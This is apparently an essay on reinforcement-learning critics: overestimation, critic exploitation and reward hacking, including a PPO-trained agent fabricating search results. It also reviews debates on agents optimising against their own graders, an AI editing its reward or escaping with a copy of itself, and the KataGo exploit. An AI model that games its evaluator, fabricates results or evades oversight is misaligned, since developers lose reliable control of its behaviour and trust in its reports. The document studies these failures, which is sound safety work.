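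The overestimate arises because the same errors affect both which option is chosen and the value it is given. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed using separate estimates for choosing and valuing. The program keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, and trains them on separate samples. It picks the option with the highest estimate in A and uses B's estimate as that option's value. The samples that made A's estimate too high had no influence on B, so B's estimate is correct on average for whichever option is chosen.

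The double estimator does not improve the choice itself. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0, and all the errors are standard normal. A picks the worse option 24% of the time, so the chosen option is worth 0.76 on average. B's estimate of the chosen option also averages 0.76, whereas A's averages 1.20. Van Hasselt describes the double estimator as sometimes too low, because 0.76 is below 1, the value of the best option, but it is an unbiased estimate of what the program will actually get.

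This result requires the two sets of errors to be independent. Suppose instead that A's and B's errors for the same option are both standard normal and have a correlation of ρ. B's error can then be written as

e_B = ρe_A + √(1 − ρ²) z

where z is a standard normal variable independent of all of A's errors. The choice depends only on A, so z averages zero for the chosen option, and B's average error there is ρ times A's. A fraction ρ of the bias therefore remains, however many options there are.

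| Options | A judges its own choice | B judges, ρ = 0.9 | B judges, ρ = 0.5 | B judges, ρ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 1.62 | 0 |

With 1,000 options, a second critic (B) whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 with those of the first (A) still leaves more bias than a single critic choosing among 10. The correlation is also hard to detect from the two critics' scores. At ρ = 0.9, B's score for the winner is lower than A's by only about a tenth of A's bias, so the scores look consistent even though both are far too high.

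### What happened on Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the idea on the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learns to play Atari video games from the screen image. DQN already computed its targets with a second network, an older copy of the main one, refreshed at intervals. In Double DQN, the main network selects the action and the older copy estimates its value. Because one network is a copy of the other, their errors are correlated, and van Hasselt and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the action and estimating its value are not fully separate.

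"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compares DQN and Double DQN on six games, with six random seeds per game and 200 million frames per run. It reports the average value each program predicted for its own best action during training, and the discounted return the finished policy actually obtained from the states it visited. Unbiased predictions would have matched these returns at the end of training. DQN's predictions consistently ended much higher than the real returns, while Double DQN's were much closer.

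In two games where DQN's overestimates became extreme, its scores fell at about the time the overestimation began. The timing alone does not show which caused the other, because a policy that worsened for some other reason would also make old predictions too high. Double DQN provides stronger evidence. It changes only how the program computes its targets, and it improved both the accuracy of the values and the scores on several games. The overestimation appeared even though Atari games are deterministic and the network is flexible, both of which favour accurate estimates.

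### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that keeps acting has some protection against overestimates. If the critic overestimates an action's value, the policy takes that action more often, the reward is lower than predicted, and the critic can use the new data to correct its estimate. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset, such as old hospital records or logs from another robot, never gets this data. Its training targets may depend on the value of an action that the dataset never pairs with the state in question. The network still outputs a value for that action, and taking the maximum favours the action if the value happens to be too high.

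Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup called this extrapolation error in their 2019 paper on batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). In one experiment, two robot-control agents learned from the same stream of data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced it. The other agent did much worse, although both used the same algorithm. BCQ trains a separate model to propose actions like those in the dataset, and uses the critic to choose only among these. This limits the choice to actions for which the critic's estimates have some support, a restriction that the calculation with ten unfamiliar actions suggests is needed.

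PPO is almost the opposite of training on a fixed dataset, because it collects new attempts for every batch. But a critic that developers freeze and keep using has the same weakness as one trained on a fixed dataset.

### A critic that preferred the wrong treatment

Dimitrov and Spigler (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL*, examined a critic after training had ruined a good policy. In their simulated tumour, cells that a drug kills compete with cells that resist it. The policy chooses a dose between 0 and 1. A cure requires 200 consecutive days with the tumour below 5% of the largest size it can sustain and with resistant cells in the minority. A hand-built teacher waits for the resistant cells to decline, then gives full doses, and finally holds the dose at 0.25. The teacher cured the tumour in every test, and a neural network trained to imitate it did so in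 all 30 runs.

Dimitrov and Spigler then tried to improve the imitator with SAC, which trains the policy directly to maximise the critic's estimate. The cure rate fell from 100% to 0% within 1,000 updates in all 15 runs. It also collapsed when they penalised the policy for departing from the imitator, and when they switched to TD3, a related method that uses the lower of two critics' estimates. After the collapse, the policy gave a low dose from the start and kept the tumour stable without ever curing it.

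To find out why, they had the critic score both the teacher's dose and the ruined policy's dose at each point in the teacher's successful treatment. The critic gave the ruined policy's dose the higher score in 96% of states, by 1.26 on average and by up to 4.89. The gap averaged 0.35 while the teacher was waiting and 1.83 in the final phase, which depends on holding a precise dose. Across ten other starting conditions, the critic scored the ruined policy's dose higher in 94.8% of states.

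Critic exploitation would produce these figures, but they do not prove it. A policy trained to maximise a critic's estimates will usually end up at actions the critic rates highly, whether or not the ratings are correct. An action value also assumes that the current policy chooses every later action. If the ruined policy would waste the benefit of the teacher's dose the next day, the critic's estimate that this one dose gains nothing could be correct. The gap is also tiny compared with the reward's bonus of 10,000 for a cure. Real returns for the two doses would settle whether the critic is right, but Dimitrov and Spigler do not report them. They call the result consistent with drift driven by the critic and limit their conclusions to this one simulated tumour.

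The speed of the collapse suggests another explanation. The imitation stage trained only the actor, so the critic was apparently untrained at the start of reinforcement learning, and its scores were soon used to update a policy that was already good. Yuan and colleagues' language model deteriorated in a similar way when its critic's initial estimates were badly wrong.

### Searching with a critic at run time

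A program can also maximise a critic's score without training the language model. It can have the model write many solutions and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N), or score partial solutions and extend only those with the highest scores (beam search). Both methods select the critic's errors in the same way as a maximum over actions does.

If solution quality and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring solution gets better as the number of candidates grows, although its score grows faster. The true result declines only if the scorer makes rare, large errors. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 40% of attempts. The scorer ranks every correct solution above every ordinary wrong one, but one attempt in 200 is a wrong solution that gets the highest score. With N attempts, the highest-scoring solution is correct with probability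 0.995ᴺ − 0.595ᴺ.

| Candidates (N) | Chosen solution is correct |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 16 | 92% |
| 64 | 73% |
| 256 | 28% |

The same scorer more than doubles accuracy with 16 candidates but reduces it to below its starting level with 256. The flaw affects only 0.5% of attempts, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely detect it. Liu and colleagues' survey similarly concludes that a reward model's accuracy at telling good answers from bad may not predict how well it works in best-of-N selection or search. It also finds that step-by-step scores often select better solutions than whole-answer scores when reliable step-level labels are available.

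Charlie Snell and colleagues observed this kind of decline in a 2024 study of extra computation at run time. Their step scorer was close to a critic, because it learned from the success rates of sampled continuations. As its budget grew, beam search lost accuracy on easier mathematics problems but continued to help on harder ones. Some of the solutions it favoured ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. The models in that study are now old, but maximising a learned estimate selects its errors whichever model is used.

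Later work has made value-guided search more useful partly by relying less on a single maximum. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses a token-level critic to choose among blocks of text, then holds a score-weighted vote among the finished answers. In the example above, 256 attempts would contain about 102 correct solutions and one or two with inflated scores, so the correct answer would easily win the vote as long as no single score could outweigh the rest.

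Searching over partial solutions adds another difficulty, because the search has to choose between attempts at the same problem, which a critic may rank poorly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with ordinary PPO and tested how well its critic ranked unfinished attempts. After 256 tokens, the critic scored a successful attempt above a failed one 96% of the time when the two could come from different problems. Most of this accuracy came from separating easy problems from hard ones. Between attempts at the same problem, the figure was 53% at 256 tokens, 48% at 512, 60% at 1,024 and 84% at 4,096, where 50% is chance. A search that used this critic to discard attempts after 512 tokens would be selecting almost entirely on error.

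### The nearest cases in language models

Clear published cases of a language model exploiting the critic that PPO trained alongside it are hard to find. Critic errors are well documented. Wang and colleagues measured misjudged changes in value, and *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that critics' predictions stay nearly flat where the true chance of success changes sharply. Neither finding shows a policy moving toward states that its critic overrates, and a flat critic gives it few such states to move toward. The shrinking answers in Yuan and colleagues' runs come closer to showing this, but the policy did not have to search for that error.

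Li and colleagues provide the best evidence that a policy can find errors in a real PPO critic. They froze their critic after 800 steps of PPO and continued to train the policy with the critic's score for the finished text as the only reward. The critic was biased against long answers, which tended to score lower than shorter answers to the same problem that were equally right or wrong (a correlation of −0.43 between length and score).

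In a first run, with an earlier version of the policy and critic, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The gap between the average score and the true share of correct answers grew from 0.19 to 0.70. Test accuracy fell by 17 points, and by step 230 it was down 32 points. Li and colleagues next subtracted an estimate of the length bias from the score. With the full correction, answers became 34% longer instead. Accuracy on AIME 2026 first rose from 21.2% to 29.2%, above the 25.0% that PPO reached with a checker. It then dropped to 16.2%, and by then the average response stated its answer 68 times, up from about twice at the start. Maximising a flawed estimate can look successful for a while, as it did in this run, where the early gains came from what the critic had right.

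Under the definitions used here, this is reward hacking, because the critic's score was the reward. Li and colleagues' final method instead gave a reward of 1 if the corrected score passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. It kept the frozen critic, with its length bias, as the baseline at λ = 1. Answer length then stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps. The policy exploited the length bias when the critic's score was used as the reward but not when the same critic served as a baseline, as the baseline theorem predicts. The threshold slowed the selection of errors but did not stop it. The share of answers that received the reward was at most 1 percentage point above the share that were correct at the start, and about 5 points above it by step 300.

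The other candidate comes from an agent that answers questions by querying a database of facts. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the agent's accuracy on one set of questions was 82.8% when trained with GRPO and 59.6% when trained with PPO. On another set, it was 65.3% and 35.7%. Under PPO, the agent began to invent database results. When asked who directed the film *Inception*, it wrote a false search result that listed Barack Obama and Albert Einstein alongside Christopher Nolan, and it named all three as directors.

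The paper explains this behaviour in two ways. In an appendix, it says that the critic could not distinguish invented results from real ones, which would suggest critic exploitation. In the main text, it says that the agent invented results to earn reward, which would be reward hacking. The second explanation seems more likely. The reward included a term for retrieving the right answer, and the agent may have earned it with text that it wrote itself. The run also used the default PPO settings of the verl training library, which set λ to 1, so the critic would have served only as a baseline. The paper shows only one example and no critic predictions. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing the critic's predictions after real and invented results with the rewards that followed.

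## Whether an agent can come to aim at its own evaluator

When Li and colleagues rewarded a policy with their frozen critic's scores, its answers grew shorter because the updates favoured short answers. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the policy had a model of the critic or was aiming for high scores. A stronger claim is that a trained agent can come to look for plans that its evaluator will rate highly. A policy that training has pushed toward short answers will go on writing them after training ends, but it won't look for other flaws in the critic. An agent that aimed at high ratings would keep looking for such flaws, and it could find ones that never came up in training.

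### Turner's argument against optimising for a grader

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, set out the danger of such an agent in a series of essays in 2022, the first of them written with Garrett Baker. Turner considers a design with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them. The designers want diamonds, so the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. They then train the actor until its main or only goal is a high grade. Turner calls this grader optimisation. In the ideal case, the actor chooses the plan

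p* = argmax Grader(p)

where the maximum runs over every plan it could carry out.

Suppose one plan makes many diamonds and gets a grade of 900, while another makes none but gets 1,000 because the grader misjudges it. An actor that values diamonds only as a way of raising the grade will choose the second plan. It therefore has a reason to search for inputs that fool the grader, whatever the grader is supposed to measure.

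The next premise is that the space of plans is vast. With ten options at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ plans. Suppose the grader is wrong about only one plan in a trillion, but grades each of those above every honest plan. That still leaves 10³⁸ overrated plans. Someone who picked five plans at random and took the best would encounter one of them about once in 200 billion tries, but an actor that finds the highest-graded plan will always choose one. This is the optimizer's curse in its strongest form, and high average accuracy doesn't prevent it. The grader would have to avoid such errors on every plan the actor could find.

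Turner's remaining premise is that nobody will build a grader this robust. A team of enhanced humans might spend 5,000 years studying each plan before grading it, but people can be manipulated, so some plan probably exists that would impair their judgement and make them return an enormous number. If the grader were instead a formula that counts the diamonds in the world 100 years from now, a plan could assemble diamonds just for the count or exploit the formula's definition of a diamond. Turner personally estimated a chance of about 95% that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

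The grader can be a calculation inside the agent's own planning, such as a prediction of how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan, so the actor doesn't need to tamper with any equipment. Turner expects the same failure even if the task is to move a single strawberry. Turner's related essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

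Turner allows exceptions. An agent cannot fool a grader that gives 1 to a single plan written in advance and 0 to everything else, and an agent with very few actions to choose from has little opportunity to trick its grader. But designers usually want an agent to find plans they could not have written themselves.

### Valuing the outcome instead of the evaluation

Turner thinks robust grading is unnecessary because an agent could care about the outcome and use evaluations only as a means. Turner gives the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard, or about working hard itself.

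At first, both versions of the boy behave well. But the boy who cares about evaluations gradually learns how his mother judges things. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that involve the gym teacher score slightly too high, and the boy starts spending time around him. Much later, he discovers that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of her return 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to use the scribbles. When his friends start talking about a video game before class, he predicts that the conversation will distract him later, so he walks away.

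This boy also evaluates plans and can make mistakes, but he considers only a few plans and has no reason to look for ones that would fool him. Similarly, an agent that values diamonds can predict that looking for flaws in its own judgement of diamonds will produce few diamonds, so it spends its time on better ways of making them. To create such an agent, Turner suggests rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds.

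That suggestion involves grading the agent, but Turner regards grading behaviour during training as a different matter. A developer who gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent touches a diamond is changing the computations that produce its behaviour. The agent need not come to want the reward or even think about it. PPO uses reward in this way, and the finished policy runs without the critic. Turner's argument therefore applies to an agent that PPO might produce, not to PPO itself, and it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such an agent.

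### Replies to Turner

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, accepted that agents which search widely for highly rated plans will find errors in the ratings, but rejected the conclusion that developers should instil values directly instead. He argued that instilling values can also go wrong. A mother might raise a boy who values difficult challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. A developer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones might reward an agent for holding it up to its camera, and so teach the agent to value pictures. An agent that learned to value pretty, transparent rocks might cover the universe in quartz. Shah argued that a fair comparison has to weigh the risk of a fooled evaluator against the risk of wrongly instilled values, and that Turner had examined only the first.

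Shah also argued that the grader can be imperfect, as long as this particular actor can't exploit its remaining errors. A well-designed grader could inspect the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself. It could reject any plan that involves searching for the grader's errors, and any plan that makes the actor much more capable without improving the grader. If its designers don't yet know whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, the grader can give the highest grade to a plan that helps them decide.

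Turner answered that values can tolerate imperfection but a maximised grade cannot. A liking for sweets consists of thousands of small habits, and a person who loses a few of them still likes sweets. A single badly overrated plan is enough to mislead an agent that optimises for a grader's score. Shah replied that the dangerous imperfections are wrong habits, such as the liking for pictures of diamonds, rather than missing ones, and that a capable agent would pursue wrong goals just as hard as right ones.

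Charles Foster, in the same discussion, defended Turner by arguing that a grader optimiser tries to exploit its grader even when everything goes according to plan. Shah objected that if everything goes according to plan, the grader has no errors to exploit. Foster used the phrase to mean only that training had given the actor the intended motivation, while Shah also took it to mean that the designers had built the intended grader.

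The most useful exchange was about Turner's pseudocode for an agent that values diamonds. The agent generates five changes to its current plan, adopts one that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats. Shah pointed out that this looks just like an actor optimising for a grader. Turner replied that the difference lies in where the proposals come from. An agent rewarded for diamonds during training would generate ideas about making diamonds, but an agent rewarded for high grades might generate the idea of studying the grader's code. Shah accepted that the training histories would differ, but noted that Turner had argued about how the finished agent is motivated and had said little about how training would produce that motivation. Shah's objection seems right, because if the same planning loop can be safe or unsafe depending on what training reinforced, the design alone cannot settle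 the argument.

Wei Dai doubted that considering fewer plans would be enough. People consider only a handful of plans at a time, yet they still fall for scams and join cults. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as widely as that society, and might then come across dangerous ideas just as often. Turner agreed that people are vulnerable, but thought most of these cases involve someone else trying to deceive them.

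Steven Byrnes, who studies the alignment of AI that works like the human brain, thought Turner's objection was really to simple graders that never change. He expects a grader to fail if its designers write it by hand, it scores plans only by their consequences, and it has to score a huge number of strange plans at once. But a grader can develop gradually as the range of plans widens, and it can give a suspicious-looking plan a lower score whatever the plan's predicted consequences.

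Byrnes also distinguished between using a grader and aiming at one. Any planner that lists options and picks the best uses some kind of grader, which in people is roughly the feeling that something is a good idea. Grader optimisation also requires the agent to model the grader itself and to have a high output from that grader as its goal. Most people do what they feel motivated to do, whereas a hedonist sets out to produce the feeling. Byrnes thinks that powerful reinforcement learning could turn an ordinary agent into a hedonistic one, but that this is not inevitable.

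After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed the disagreement to unclear writing and added a definition. An agent counts as a grader optimiser only if the grader's output is the main or only thing it optimises. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun does not qualify. The definition makes the argument easier to defend, but the argument no longer covers most systems that contain a critic.

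### What the actor learns about the critic's faults

A participant in a related online discussion argued that ordinary training could create the problem if gradients flow back from the critic into the actor. The actor would then absorb a lot of information about the critic's weaknesses without ever inspecting the critic's code. For example, if the critic overvalues blue diamonds, training pushes the actor harder toward blue diamonds than toward others. Later, in a room with a bucket of blue paint, a sufficiently intelligent actor might paint its diamonds blue. The participant thought plain policy-gradient training without a critic was safer in this respect but needed far more samples.

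The claim that an agent can come to aim at its own evaluator fits DDPG and SAC best, because they train the policy by following the gradient of the critic's estimate. In PPO, no gradient passes from the critic to the actor. When PPO trains a language model, the actor receives one advantage value for each token it sampled, which gives no direct information about the thousands of other tokens it could have sampled.

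But the actor can learn the same preference from advantages if training bootstraps. Suppose blue and white diamonds give the same reward, but the critic overrates the position beside a blue one. As with actions A and B earlier, this error enters the advantage with a weight of 1 − λ. At λ = 0, the actor therefore learns to prefer blue diamonds almost as it would from a direct gradient, while at λ = 1 the error has no effect on average.

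Either route can give the actor a preference for blue diamonds, but not the knowledge that the critic overrates them. If the actor later paints its diamonds blue, it is acting on a wrongly instilled value of the kind that worried Shah. To become a grader optimiser, it would have to predict how the critic would score many plans and choose between them on that basis. A PPO policy receives neither the critic's parameters nor its scores as input, so it would have to infer the critic's tendencies from its own training history. It is harder to rule out that the actor learns these tendencies when it shares a network with the critic, because training the critic then also shapes the features the actor uses.

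Another participant in the discussion argued that the critic's worst errors usually have no influence. A critic might assign an absurdly high value to possessing counterfeit money, but if the agent never obtained any during training, no update made it more likely to seek some. This argument is strong for PPO, although it leaves out generalisation. An actor that learned to seek blue diamonds may also seek painted ones, even if it has never encountered any. The argument is weaker for DDPG, whose actor can follow the critic's gradient toward untried actions. It fails for agents that use a critic while planning, because they can evaluate predicted situations that they have never encountered. Neither participant offered an experiment.

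### Putting alignment in the critic

Byrnes works mainly on agents that use a world model to predict what a plan will lead to and a critic to judge whether the result is good. He believes that the human brain works roughly like this. In such an agent, the critic stays in use after training, and its output determines whether the agent carries out a plan, before any reward arrives. Alignment can therefore fail because the reward function rewards the wrong behaviour, or because the critic generalises from past rewards in a way the designers did not intend. A commenter on Byrnes's work listed the actor as another source of failure, since it may not learn to maximise the critic's output.

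Byrnes illustrates the critic's power with addictive drugs. Many people refuse to try a drug that would be highly rewarding because they predict that addiction would ruin their lives. In his terms, the reward function rates the drug as good, but the critic rates the plan to take it as bad, and the critic's rating determines what the person does. Some people even change their own reward function to match the critic, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is admirable in a person, but a developer would be alarmed if an AI edited its own reward function. The critic will normally learn from a bad plan once the agent has tried it, and Byrnes expects an agent that keeps learning to become familiar with new situations as it encounters them. However, this correction comes too late if the agent's plan was to escape with a copy of itself.

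The same picture gives a reason to doubt that agents will usually aim at their own reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button, and it knows that a wire behind the wall carries the signal. Byrnes expects it to want the button pressed, and perhaps to seize control of the button, but not necessarily to cut into the wall and short the wire, because the critic that judges this plan has so far learned to value the button. If the agent shorted the wire once, the critic would update and the agent would want to do it again, much as a person can become addicted after trying a drug.

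Another exchange applied similar reasoning to the critic. Suppose an agent whose current aim is to make a million dollars thinks of inspecting its own critic to find out what would score well. One commenter argued that the critic would rate this thought poorly because it brings in no money, so training would gradually discourage it. Another replied that this describes a dumb agent, since a smart one compares several plans before acting. Comparing more plans does make the agent more likely to choose one that the critic overrates, but it does not by itself give the agent the goal of a high score.

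Byrnes says that he has no worked-out plan for giving such an agent safe motives, and that nobody else does either. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, proposes intervening on the critic. If the critic governs an agent's planning, developers could set the critic's values by hand. For example, they would prompt the system to think about human flourishing, then strengthen the connections to the critic from the concepts active at that moment. The edited critic would guide the agent's plans immediately and train its habits over time.

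Herd bases this on evidence that dopamine, a brain chemical, carries a signal much like a critic's. If a red light reliably comes on three seconds before a mouse gets food, the mouse's brain begins to release dopamine at the light instead of at the food. When the light predicts food only half the time, the response to the light is roughly half as large. Herd extrapolates from this to abstract human values such as freedom, though most of the precise measurements come from animals doing simple tasks. Developers would also still have to decide which values to write in, find the right concepts inside the network, and keep the values from drifting.

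Herd notes that the critic must distinguish imagining freedom from making a plan that will bring it about, because an agent that could reward itself just by thinking would not function. Herd expects a critic to learn this easily, but one of Turner's examples raises a further difficulty. In it, an agent rates plans by how strongly they activate its concept of a diamond. Even if the critic has the right concept, a wide enough search would find a plan that activates it more strongly than real diamonds do.

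A reader objected to Herd's proposal on other grounds. The reader argued that heroin would excite the brain's reward system, yet most people do not want it, so their preferences must lie partly in the actor's learned behaviour. A developer who edited only the critic would miss that part. Herd replied that the critic trained the actor, and that when people think ahead to withdrawal and squalor, the critic rates that prospect as terrible. They disagree partly because they use "critic" differently. The reader's critic is close to what Byrnes calls the reward function. If "critic" means a learned predictor of future reward, it can rate heroin as a bad plan even though the drug itself is rewarding. The objection still applies to habits, which Herd agrees can run without the critic.

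### Helper models as targets

The safety research organisation FAR.AI argues more broadly in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that a powerful system is likely to exploit the helper models that train or check it. Most alignment proposals rely on such helpers, and FAR.AI argues that a moderately well-resourced attacker can exploit any current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task. It notes that the attacker may be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as gradient descent, rather than an agent with a goal, so the argument also covers a policy that training has merely pushed toward a helper's errors.

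FAR.AI gave several approaches subjective ratings for how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how strong its incentive to do so would be.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Using AI to help people supervise AI, for example through debate | Medium | High | High |
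| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitating a model that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools for auditing a finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The same reasoning applies to critics, although they are not on the list. An agent has no incentive to exploit a critic that serves only as a baseline. The incentive is strongest when the agent searches for plans that its critic rates highly, and it is then as strong as with a reward model.

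The best evidence in FAR.AI's case comes from KataGo, a Go program that combines search with a neural network that evaluates positions. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. The attack still worked when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. A learned evaluator can therefore have serious faults even when the program using it is superhuman and searches extensively. But exposing these faults took an opponent trained to beat KataGo. KataGo's own search also looks for positions that its network rates highly, and it still plays ordinary games at a superhuman level. This fits Turner's distinction between an agent that may stumble on its evaluator's errors and one that looks for them.

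FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers will solve this kind of vulnerability before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will. It therefore favours research on alignment methods that still work when a helper system has exploitable faults, over relying on developers to remove every fault first.

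## Shared blind spots that come from shared experience

When KataGo lost at Go to the opponent trained to beat it, it did not play the move that would have saved its stones, and it still estimated that it was almost certain to win. A critic should help in such cases, because its prediction should fall when the policy makes a bad move. But it cannot help if it errs in the same places as the policy, which is a real possibility because both learn from the same attempts.

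### What counts as a shared blind spot

The term "blind spot" has an older use in reinforcement learning that involves only the agent. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan et al., 2018) defines blind spots as regions where an agent makes unexpected errors because its training environment differs from the real world. In the paper's example, a self-driving car learns in a simulator without ambulances, so it fails to pull over for one on a real road. The paper proposes training a separate model on human feedback to predict where such errors will occur, so that the agent can ask for help. A critic trained in the same simulator could not predict the ambulance error, because its training data would include no failures involving ambulances.

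A definition of a shared blind spot has to cover both networks. Take a state s in which the policy usually chooses action a, and let b be the best of the other actions. The amount by which b beats a is

D(s) = Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)

If D is positive, the policy is making a mistake. The critic's estimate of D is D̂(s) = Q̂(s, b) − Q̂(s, a). For a language model, the token determines the next state, so Q̂(s, b) is the critic's prediction for the text with token b added. The critic hides the mistake when D is positive but D̂ is zero or negative, which can happen because it overrates the policy's choice or underrates the better one.

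A single hidden mistake could be a coincidence. The blind spot is shared if the critic errs in the policy's favour more often where the policy is wrong than where it is right:

P(D̂ < D − c | D > 0) > P(D̂ < D − c | D ≤ 0)

where c is the smallest error that matters. Suppose that a policy makes mistakes in 100 out of 1,000 states and that the critic makes an error of this kind, large enough to hide a mistake, in 100 states as well. If the errors are unrelated, they will coincide in about 10 states. If they coincide in 50, the critic hides half of the policy's mistakes instead of a tenth, although its overall error rate is still 10%.

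The table shows how this differs from other kinds of error, using a hypothetical agent that repairs software. The agent always patches the code immediately, although it could reproduce the bug first. In each pair of numbers, the first is for patching immediately and the second is for reproducing the bug first.

| Bug | True chance of success | Critic's prediction | Why the agent patches at once | Case |
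| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typing error | 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.9 / 0.8 | It is the better choice | No error |
| Crash | 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.4 / 0.7 | Training has not yet changed the habit | Mistake that the critic registers |
| Misplaced button | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 0.7 | It is the better choice | Ordinary critic error |
| Timing fault | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.2 | It has almost never tried anything else | Shared blind spot |
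| Fault in an unfamiliar programming language | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.7 | It carries over a habit from familiar languages | Shared blind spot |
| Memory leak | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.6 | The critic overrated patching, and training moved the agent toward it | Critic exploitation |

The memory leak and the two shared blind spots cannot be told apart from the finished networks alone, because in all three the agent makes the worse choice and the critic prefers it. They differ in how the mistake arose. With the memory leak, the critic's error came first, and an accurate critic or a λ of 1 would have prevented the harm. With the timing fault, a λ of 1 would change little, since real outcomes carry no information about an option the agent never takes. The tumour experiment shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart afterwards.

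In PPO, even an exact critic would not correct the habit with timing faults, because PPO scores only the actions that the policy sampled. The critic's blind spot is therefore more a missed opportunity than a cause of harm in PPO. It matters more in methods that use the critic to evaluate untried actions, such as SAC or search, and to anyone who wants to use a drop in the critic's prediction as a warning.

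### Why the critic learns little about what the policy never does

Let d(s) be the share of the training data that comes from state s. A critic that learns from final marks minimises, apart from a constant,

Σₛ d(s) (V̂(s) − V(s))²

A state that the policy never visits has a d(s) of 0 and drops out of the sum. As with untried actions in a fixed dataset, the critic's prediction there depends entirely on generalisation. Rarely visited states also have little effect on the loss. Suppose the critic predicts 0.99 where the true value is 0.01, in one state out of every 2,000. This adds about 0.0005 to the loss, about the same as an error of 0.022 in every state. A network with limited capacity can therefore lower its loss more by making small improvements to its predictions in common states than by fixing a large error in a rare one.

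The same weight appears in the policy's update. A language model gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. On average, a policy-gradient step changes the score of action b in state s in proportion to

d(s) π(b | s) A(s, b)

If the policy never reaches s, neither the policy nor the critic learns about it. If the policy reaches s but chooses b only once in 10,000 times, then a batch of 512 attempts that all pass through s will contain b about once in 20 batches. The policy gets almost no push toward b, and the critic gets almost no examples of what follows it. This holds even if the two networks are entirely separate, though shared weights and a common starting model can also make their errors coincide.

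Shared experience tends to hide better alternatives from the critic, but not frequent failures, because a policy that fails often gives its critic many failures to learn from. If the agent in the table patches hundreds of timing faults and fails at 70% of them, the critic will learn to predict about 0.3. It won't learn that the other option would have succeeded 70% of the time. The critic can be confident while the policy fails only if the situation is rare or absent in training, as with the unfamiliar programming language. The best-known experiments involve situations that are rare or absent in training.

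### The coin in CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) examined an actor and its critic separately in a situation that was new to both. They used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, an arcade-style game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the attempt. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

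After 200 million steps of training, the agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not detect it would have, so the coin still had some influence.

To find out what the critic's predictions depended on, Langosco and colleagues averaged them over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated which parts of the image affected the prediction most. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, although this method alone could not rule out that the coin had some influence.

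This meets the definition of a shared blind spot. When the coin is in the middle of a level, running past it is a mistake. Judging by these averages, the coin's presence does not raise the critic's predictions for nearby positions, and the predictions increase as the agent nears the end of the level. They are therefore highest after the agent has passed the only reward.

But the two networks had learned different wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic's prediction peaked when the agent stood just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor with the same goal would have stopped there or turned back, but the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because it differed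 from the critic's goal, which itself differed from the reward.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, meaning they tend to generalise differently. This may be partly because their tasks differ. In almost every training state, the actor could do well by moving right. The critic had to predict the remaining reward, and the wall was a good sign that the dangers were over. The difference is more striking because both networks used the same convolutional layers to process the image.

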